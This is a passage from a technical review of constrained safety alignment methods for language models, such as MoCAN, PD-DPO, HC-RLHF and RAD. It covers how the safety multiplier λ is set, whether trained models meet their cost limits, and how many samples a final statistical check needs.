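The one-shot results are hard to reconcile with the earlier MoCAN test. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the predicted margin was 2.82 and the measured gain was between 2.49 and 3.07. When Zhang and colleagues set a target margin of 3 for the one-shot method, they got 0.35. Both experiments nominally used the same reference model, scorers, preference dataset and β.

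The earlier models went through the pairs three times in batches of 16, and the later ones four times in batches of 32. Zhang and colleagues found that 64 responses per prompt were enough to set λ, while the earlier experiment used 128. But fewer responses tend to raise λ for strict margins, which would make the models safer, so the smaller number can't explain the shortfall.

The two papers also seem to disagree about the λ that a given margin requires, before any training. In the earlier test, a margin of 5.39 needed λ = 2. In Zhang and colleagues' plot of λ against the number of prompts, λ stays below about 1.4 even for a margin of 10. The prompts, the sampling or the scoring must have differed, but it is unclear which.

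Some of the one-shot runs may also have trained badly. The model for a margin of 6 is both safer and more helpful than the models for margins of 3, 4 and 5, which should not happen if all four are close to their tilted policies. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much of this is due to chance.

LARA leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it has no training gap, and it met every feasible limit with its calculated λ. This suggests that the calculation can be accurate and that misses of 2 points or more come from training or a mismatch in the setup. The accuracy in the MoCAN test may therefore not carry over to a new training recipe, even on the same data.

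### Two limits at once

Zhang and colleagues also tested the iterated method with two constraints, each with its own multiplier. They started from LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on a public Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, and maximised helpfulness while requiring minimum improvements in harmlessness and humour. A separate small model scored each quality. They tried 14 combinations of the two minimums and measured the results on 2,000 test prompts.

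They describe both constraints as generally satisfied, which is fair for most combinations. When they asked for improvements of 0.5 in both, for example, they got 0.54 in harmlessness and 0.56 in humour. In three combinations, however, at least one interval lies wholly below the target:

| Target: harmlessness, humour | Measured harmlessness | Measured humour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.17) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
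| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.28) |
| 0.3, 1.2 | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.22) | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.00) |

In total, the runs clearly missed five of the 28 constraints. Two of the three combinations have modest targets, and other runs met much stricter ones, so the limits were achievable. This experiment made only three passes, so λ probably had too little time to settle. Another run had a humour target of 0.45 and reached 0.74.

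Helpfulness fell as the targets rose, from a gain of 1.11 points with both targets at 0.2 to a loss of 0.02 points with both at 1. These results again come from the same scorers used to set the multipliers.

### What other judges can add

Both papers also used a general-purpose language model as a judge that had no part in setting λ. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's responses with the reference model's. The safety prompts came from the Safe RLHF project and the helpfulness prompts from AlpacaEval, a public set of everyday instructions. As λ rose, the judge preferred MoCAN models more often for safety and less often for helpfulness, so the multiplier's effect was not limited to the Beaver cost model's scores.

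Like other win rates, these can't show whether a model met its margin. The judge's safety instructions list 14 kinds of harm, but they also say that a response which is already safe should try to offer more helpful information. A model can therefore win on safety partly by being more useful.

With nearly the same instructions, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare iterated and one-shot models. It rated the iterated models higher on both qualities at most margins. On 100 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it rated them safer at every margin, including a margin of 8, where the Beaver cost model had scored the one-shot model as slightly safer on the ordinary test prompts. The intervals for the Beaver scores overlap, so the two results don't clearly conflict, but they show that the ranking can depend on the judge and the prompts.

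Models with similar average safety gains can differ in how safely they answer a given prompt. The two models trained for a margin of 7 had average gains of 6.5 and 7.1. When asked how to launder money, the one-shot model listed nine methods, while the iterated model declined in a muddled answer about launderers using legal processes.

### Why PeCAN's margins are less reliable

Huang and colleagues did not test whether PeCAN met its margins, because PeCAN doesn't use reward and safety models. They found that its preliminary models produce less reliable preference probabilities, which is a calibration problem. If a model is calibrated, people make the choices to which it gives an 80% probability about 80% of the time.

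Poor calibration matters more for meeting a safety margin than for ranking responses. Suppose the preliminary safety model always identifies the safer response but overstates every difference in safety by a factor of k. PeCAN then finds a λ that achieves the margin b on the inflated scale, so the real improvement is only b/k. In the toy case with β = 1, a margin of 0.6 and k = 2, the calculation returns λ ≈ 0.40 instead of 1.19. The final model gives A 35% of the time and improves safety by 0.3, half of what the developer asked for. If the safety model understates the differences, with k = 0.8, the improvement is 0.75 and the final model is less helpful than it needs to be.

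Errors in the helpfulness model harm safety less. They change λ and may make the final model less useful, but an optimal policy for the distorted reward would still meet the safety margin.

DPO tends to overstate differences between responses when each pair has only one label and training continues for a long time. A developer could estimate the scale factor k on held-out human comparisons and divide the safety log-ratios by it before computing λ. This correction needs no new responses from the trained model, but it can't fix errors that vary from one response to another.

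### How the methods compare on common prompts

Du and colleagues compared PD-DPO with several other methods on the same test prompts. All the models derive from the reproduction of Alpaca-7B, and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round scored the responses. The methods differ in whether they used rollouts during training and in the limit they were meant to satisfy.

| Model | Rollouts during training | Intended limit |
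|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v3 (Safe RLHF) | For the weights and λ | Expected cost of at most −3, on its own round's cost model |
| SafeDPO | None | Every response safe |
| PeCAN, λ = 3.2 | None | A margin on its implied safety score |
| SACPO | None | None used; λ set by hand |
| P-SACPO | None | None used; mixture of two models set by hand |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 to 4 | None | Expected cost of at most 0, not used to set λ |
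| PD-DPO-adaLag | For λ only | Expected cost of at most 1.495, on a different cost model |

On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver-v3 had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. PD-DPO with λ set to 2, 3 or 4 did about as well as P-SACPO and better than the other methods without rollouts. Du and colleagues report that the adaptive version clearly beat P-SACPO.

Beaver-v3's lead doesn't show how much rollouts help, because its training also included three rounds of new human labels and hundreds of red-team prompts, while PD-DPO used existing comparisons.

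Both versions of PD-DPO beat all the other models, including Beaver-v3, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Few of these questions are likely to lead to the kind of harm that the cost model learned to detect, so the result is better evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar prompts than of their safety under attack. Still, the change in ranking shows that results on one set of prompts are a weak basis for choosing a method.

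The values of λ in this comparison are on different scales. Huang and colleagues' example of a PeCAN model with λ = 3.2 used β = 0.025, a quarter of the value in their MoCAN experiments, and its safety scores came from a DPO model. So a PD-DPO model with λ = 3 does not necessarily penalise harm by a similar amount.

The judging was more independent than in the MoCAN test, because PeCAN uses no cost model and PD-DPO-adaLag took its λ from a different cost model from the one used for scoring. But the scorers and most of the trained models were trained on closely related sets of human labels, so they may make the same mistakes.

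A model that scores higher on both scales is preferable, but higher scores don't show that the method can hit a chosen limit. PD-DPO with λ = 3 ended far below its nominal threshold. Three of the four PD-DPO-adaLag runs ended above theirs, though they were measured with a different cost model from the one used to set λ. Measuring each finished model with both cost models would show how much of that excess comes from the difference in scale between the cost models and how much from setting λ too low.

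## How can one check that the constraint holds, and with how many samples?

To check a finished model, a developer samples its responses to held-out prompts, scores them with the cost model and compares the average score with the threshold. This check is valid regardless of how the developer chose λ or whether training reached the tilted policy.

The check also takes much less time than training with rollouts. Zhang and colleagues' iterated method took 150 minutes to sample and score 115,200 responses. At that speed, a final check with 4,000 responses would take about five minutes.

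### How many responses are enough?

If n independent responses have costs with standard deviation s, a one-sided 95% upper bound on the expected cost is approximately

measured average + 1.645·s/√n

The model passes if this bound is no higher than d. For the C-DPO model with λ = 0.4, Liu and colleagues measured an average cost of −0.58 with a standard deviation of 16.70, and they set the threshold d at zero. With those values, the bound falls below zero only if the sample size n is more than (1.645 × 16.70/0.58)², or about 2,250.

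They scored 10,000 responses, five to each of 2,000 prompts, and responses to the same prompt tend to have similar costs. If this similarity is negligible, the standard error is 0.17 and the upper bound on the expected cost is −0.31. If all five responses to a prompt always have the same cost, the sample is only as informative as 2,000 independent responses. The standard error is then 0.37 and the bound is 0.03, so the data do not establish that the expected cost is below zero. The bound reaches zero when the costs of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of about 0.86. That would be a high correlation, so the model probably met the limit, but the published standard deviation is not enough to confirm it.

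One response to each of 10,000 prompts would have given a standard error of 0.17 regardless of the correlation. Adding prompts therefore improves the final check most, but computing λ in advance requires many responses per prompt.

If the true expected cost is −0.58, even a test with 2,250 independent responses has only a 50% chance of passing, because half of all samples of that size have a higher average cost and fail. The table shows how many independent responses a developer needs, assuming the same standard deviation.

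| True distance below the limit | For an even chance of passing | For a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75,000 | 239,000 |
| 0.58 | 2,250 | 7,100 |
| 1 | 755 | 2,390 |
| 3 | 84 | 265 |

When the limit binds, the optimal λ puts the expected cost exactly at the limit, and a model trained with that λ fails the check 95% of the time, however large the sample. A developer who wants statistical evidence that the constraint holds has to aim for an expected cost somewhat below the limit and accept a small loss of helpfulness.

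Testing several models and releasing one that passes weakens the evidence. If five models are all just over the limit and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. Lowering each test's error rate to 1% solves the problem but doubles the number of responses needed. It is usually simpler to choose a model first and then test it on a fresh sample.

### A test that can reject the model

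HC-RLHF makes this check part of the algorithm. Chittepu and colleagues based it on the Seldonian framework, in which the user of a learning algorithm defines unsafe behaviour and sets the highest acceptable probability, δ, of getting an unsafe result. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. Train the model on the first set with a tightened cost limit.
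3. Sample the trained model's responses to the second set, and compute an upper bound on its expected cost with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the original limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The tightened limit in step 2 adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. This makes λ settle at a higher value, which gives the model a margin in the test. With 4,000 test responses, 90% confidence and a standard deviation of 10, the test requires an average cost only 0.2 points below the threshold, while the recommended training settings aim for about 7 points below.

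The reward model usually scored HC-RLHF's responses higher than Safe RLHF's, even though such a strict limit should reduce helpfulness. Where both models gave safe responses, HC-RLHF's scored higher in 70% of comparisons on Llama-3.2-3B and 92% on Qwen2.5-3B. The reason may be that HC-RLHF uses a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from Safe RLHF's PPO.

HC-RLHF can return a model that violates the limit only if the upper bound from the test is below the model's true expected cost. This happens with probability at most δ, regardless of how training went, which proves the safety guarantee. However, the probability that a returned model is unsafe can be higher than δ. For example, if training always produced models slightly over the limit, almost 10% of them would pass at δ = 0.1, and every model returned would be unsafe.

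"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer who gets this result might go back to the base model, but that model could also exceed the limit.

The guarantee covers the average learned cost on prompts from the same distribution as the test set. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point, so a certified expected cost below zero has no fixed meaning in terms of actual harm. The published algorithm's final test also compares the raw costs with zero, which is correct only when the threshold is zero. For any other threshold, the developer has to subtract the threshold from the costs first.

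The bound in step 3 assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of responses unless a few extreme costs dominate. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that costs stay within a known range, but it widens the allowance from 0.2 to 1.4 when that range is 80 points.

To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, each time with 1,000 resampled training examples, δ = 0.1 and a threshold of zero. None of the returned models was unsafe on a large held-out set. Zero failures in 30 runs is just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. But all 30 models passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the cautious training worked, but not that the test can reject an unsafe model.

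### Can stored responses replace the new sample?

A developer could try to avoid even this small sample by reweighting scored responses from the reference model. Each response gets the weight w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and the weighted average of the costs estimates the trained model's expected cost. These weights use the trained model's actual probabilities, so they reflect training errors, unlike the weights used to set λ.

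A few responses often carry almost all the weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how many equally weighted responses would be about as informative. For large samples it is roughly n/E_ref[w²]. If the combined scores for each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, 10,000 stored responses have an effective sample size of about 9,100 for the tilted policy at β = 1, but only about one at β = 0.1.

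*OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models from logged data, explains why long responses make this worse. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between two models accumulate. If the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of just 0.1 per token and the tokens vary independently, 10,000 responses of 300 tokens have an effective sample size of about 500. At 512 tokens, it falls to about 60.

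Measurements show similar losses in effective sample size. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated sepsis treatment policies on 500 held-out treatment records. For an unmodified language model, the effective sample size was 2.1, and a single record carried 63% of the weight, even with the ratios capped at each step. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports a gentler decline on 3,973 maths prompts, with an effective sample size of about 25 when the policy being evaluated picked the best of 256 responses.

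A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that the stored data may still lack responses that the new model is likely to produce. In the earlier three-response example, C made up 1% of the reference model's responses and 42% of the trained model's. If C is missing from the stored sample, the remaining weights are 0.40 for A and 0.77 for B. The effective sample size is then about 91% of the total, which looks excellent. The problem shows up in the average weight, which is 0.59 when it should be close to 1.

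*Causal Judge Evaluation* also points out that language models differ from medicine, where researchers often can't try out a new policy. Generating new text is cheap but having experts grade it is expensive, so it makes sense to score several thousand new responses with the cost model and have people grade a small subset.

In the three-response example, the cost model estimates the trained model's expected cost at −0.6, but the true value is 0.24. If people correctly grade 100 of the trained model's responses, their grades will exceed the learned costs by about 0.84 on average, with a standard error of 0.10. Adding that difference to the cost model's estimate gives about 0.24, which violates the constraint.

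### What a limit on the average permits

The threshold d only loosely controls the probability of harmful responses, although Dai and colleagues describe it as a control on that probability. If costs lie between −20 and 20, a threshold of −3 allows almost 85% of responses to have costs slightly above zero, provided the rest score −20.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem called "safety compensation", in which very safe responses make up for unsafe ones.

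The optimal λ can produce the same effect. Suppose the toy case has two equally common prompts, and the reference model gives the harmful response A 50% of the time to the first and 90% to the second. With β = 1 and a limit of zero on the average cost, the optimal λ is about 1.05. The tilted policy then gives A 25% of the time to the first prompt and 75% to the second. Their expected costs are −0.5 and 0.5, which average to zero.

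Peng and colleagues measured how often models trained from Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. The middle columns use the public Beaver cost model on PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. The last column uses GPT-4's judgement, mostly on prompts from other safety datasets. RePO is their own method.

| Model | Average cost | Responses with cost ≤ 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
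| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

Safe RLHF's average was 12.5 points below zero, yet more than 9% of its responses had positive costs. For SACPO, the figure was 19%.

Rare, severe harms are even harder to control with an average, because a cost model trained on comparisons doesn't measure severity well. If 99% of people agree that one response is more harmful than another, the Bradley–Terry gap is 4.6 points, whether the worse response is an insult or a working recipe for a poison. A response with a cost of 20 that appears once in 10,000 responses adds only 0.002 to the average. The final check could easily miss it too. If a kind of harm never appears in 4,000 responses, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,300 at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 responses with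 no cases.

### Limits on the worst responses

One alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst responses, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst fraction p, *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives a standard formula, which in the notation used here is

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(0, c − η)]/p

The best η is the cost that only a fraction p of responses exceed. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that only responses whose cost exceeds η then count towards the tail penalty.

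For a fixed η, the limit is an ordinary expected-cost limit with a modified cost, so the one-time calculation of λ still works. The developer repeats the search for several values of η and keeps the one with the best achievable objective. The modified cost changes the scale of λ. In the original toy case with one prompt and β = 1, the worst 20% of responses have an average cost of at most zero when the model gives A at most 10% of the time, which requires λ ≈ 1.60 with the original cost. With the modified cost and η = −1, the difference in cost between A and B is five times as large, so λ ≈ 0.32.

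Checking a tail limit also takes more data. If costs are normally distributed, estimating the average of the worst 5% takes about six times as many responses as estimating the overall average to the same precision. The developer must also choose p. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model that can adapt to different CVaR levels at inference time, but leaves open how to choose the level.

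*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Ideally, the trained model would have a lower cost at every quantile, including the median and the 95th percentile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. In practice, RAD adds up the improvements over all quantiles and requires the total to be at least κ. Weights on the quantiles can emphasise the worst responses, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR.

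RAD still has a single λ, which rises when the total improvement is too small. In each round, it samples responses from the current model to estimate the quantiles and credits each response for the cost quantiles it stays below. The constraint is not the average of a fixed score, so the usual formula for the tilted policy doesn't apply directly.

Because the total counts only improvements, a model can satisfy the constraint and still have a worse tail than the reference model. Suppose every reference response has a cost of 0. A model with costs of −12 on 90% of responses and 50 on the other 10% has a total improvement of 10.8, which satisfies the constraint at the κ = 10 used in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint does not certify dominance, but say that quantiles where the trained model is worse typically disappear near convergence. The published formula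 gives little reason to expect this because, before smoothing, it does nothing to lower the cost at a quantile where the trained model is already worse than the reference model.

Several versions of RAD were trained on Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds each. According to the cost model used in training, 97% of responses were safe with CVaR weights, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The average cost was higher, so the method traded average safety for a better tail, and it also lost some helpfulness. With equal weights on all quantiles, 92% of responses were safe, so comparing distributions didn't help without extra weight on the tail.

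A stricter alternative is to limit every response, as SafeDPO does. Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, does this with reinforcement learning by replacing the cost with max(0, c), so safe responses can no longer compensate for unsafe ones. But the average of max(0, c) cannot be below zero, so Slater's condition fails and there may be no finite optimal λ. RePO's λ rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response, up to a cap, and never falls. Peng and colleagues call it a penalty and explicitly not a Lagrange multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects that limiting every response makes training brittle because the worst violation dominates. RePO avoids part of this problem by averaging the violations.

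A limit on the expected cost for each prompt lies between these extremes, but it needs a separate λ for each prompt. In the example with two prompts, the values would be 0.5 and 1.60 instead of a shared 1.05. A developer can calculate these values for stored prompts but would need a way to predict λ for new ones.

### When the prompts, judge or settings change

After training, the effect of λ is fixed in the model's weights and doesn't adjust when usage changes. If the second prompt in the example rises from 50% to 80% of traffic, the average cost rises from 0 to 0.30 even though the model hasn't changed. Reporting the expected cost for each category of prompt lets the developer recompute the average for a new mix. The highest category average is also an upper limit on the average cost for any mix, as long as the distribution of prompts within each category stays the same.

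Adversarial users violate that last assumption by searching for prompts on which the model fails. Chittepu and colleagues say in the HC-RLHF paper that the method's guarantee can degrade if users rephrase requests to evade detection or if harmful prompts become more common. Testing on more samples from the old distribution does not prevent this.

In Peng and colleagues' table, the share of Safe RLHF's responses judged safe fell from 90.6% to 51.2% with new prompts and a new judge. SACPO was less safe than Safe RLHF according to the original judge, a cost model, but safer according to the new one, GPT-4. Because the prompts and the judge changed together, the comparison can't show which mattered more. Scoring the responses to the new prompts with the original cost model would separate the two effects.

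The choice of judge alone can change the result of the check. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, the model gave a positive cost to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The paper argues that the model can also miss harmful answers that lack such words, which would make the final check too optimistic.

RAD's results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, suggest that weighting the tail helps somewhat under distribution shift. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. With one tail-heavy weighting, RAD beat Safe RLHF in 30% of comparisons, lost 21%, and tied the rest. With CVaR weights it won 29% and lost 25%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. With equal weights it won 38% and lost 40%.

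Generation settings can also change the expected cost. Raising the temperature makes unlikely choices more common. In the original toy case, a model that gives A 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 gives it 28% of the time at 1.5, and its expected cost rises from −0.6 to −0.43. Lowering the temperature can also raise the expected cost, because it makes A more common wherever A is already the more likely response. The final check should therefore use the same settings as deployment and be repeated if those settings change.

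### Correcting λ with a small sample

A developer can also use a small sample to adjust λ. The procedure is to compute λ from fixed data, train once, measure the trained model's expected cost, and then set

λ ← λ + β·(measured cost − target cost)/E_x[Var_λ(c)]

with a floor at zero. The stored scores already provide an estimate of the variance, so the sample only has to measure the average cost. The developer then retrains the model with the new λ and tests it on fresh responses.

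In the toy case with β = 1 and d = −0.6, suppose training at λ = 1.19 produces a network that outputs A 25% of the time. Its expected cost is then −0.5, which exceeds the limit by 0.1. The correction divides this excess by the variance under the tilted policy, 0.64, and so raises λ by 0.16, to 1.35. If retraining makes the same error in the log-odds, the new network's expected cost is −0.61, just inside the limit.

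The correction to λ can't be more precise than the measurement of the cost. With a standard deviation of 17, the average cost over 4,000 independent responses has a standard error of 0.27. If the cost falls by 6.5 points per unit of λ, that is an error of about 0.04 in λ. To have a 90% chance of passing a final test on another 4,000 responses, the new model needs an expected cost about 0.8 below the threshold, so the target should be set at least 0.8 below it.

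Theory can't yet replace sampling from the finished model. In the LARA paper, Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a λ computed from stored responses. The bound shrinks as the number of prompts and responses grows, but it contains factors that are exponential in 1/β. With scores between −1 and 1, a search range of 0 to 1 for λ and β = 0.1, the bound requires more than 10⁷⁰ responses per prompt to limit the error in the estimated cost to 0.1. LARA worked well with 20, so the bound is far too pessimistic to certify that a real model meets the constraint. A few thousand responses from the finished model can certify this for a given cost model and set of prompts.

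If retraining is too expensive, the developer can adjust the outputs instead. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets thresholds on scores to keep several risks within chosen limits. On answers from Alpaca-7B, with two limits on safety and one on uncertainty, it achieved a better objective value than an earlier method across a wide range of limits.

There is little direct evidence for correcting λ just once. The closest comes from Zhang and colleagues' iterated method, but it made three corrections with 38,400 responses each, and its runs differed from the one-shot runs in more than λ. A direct test would take one-shot models that missed their limits, retrain each with a single corrected λ, and compare them with models retrained at the old λ.
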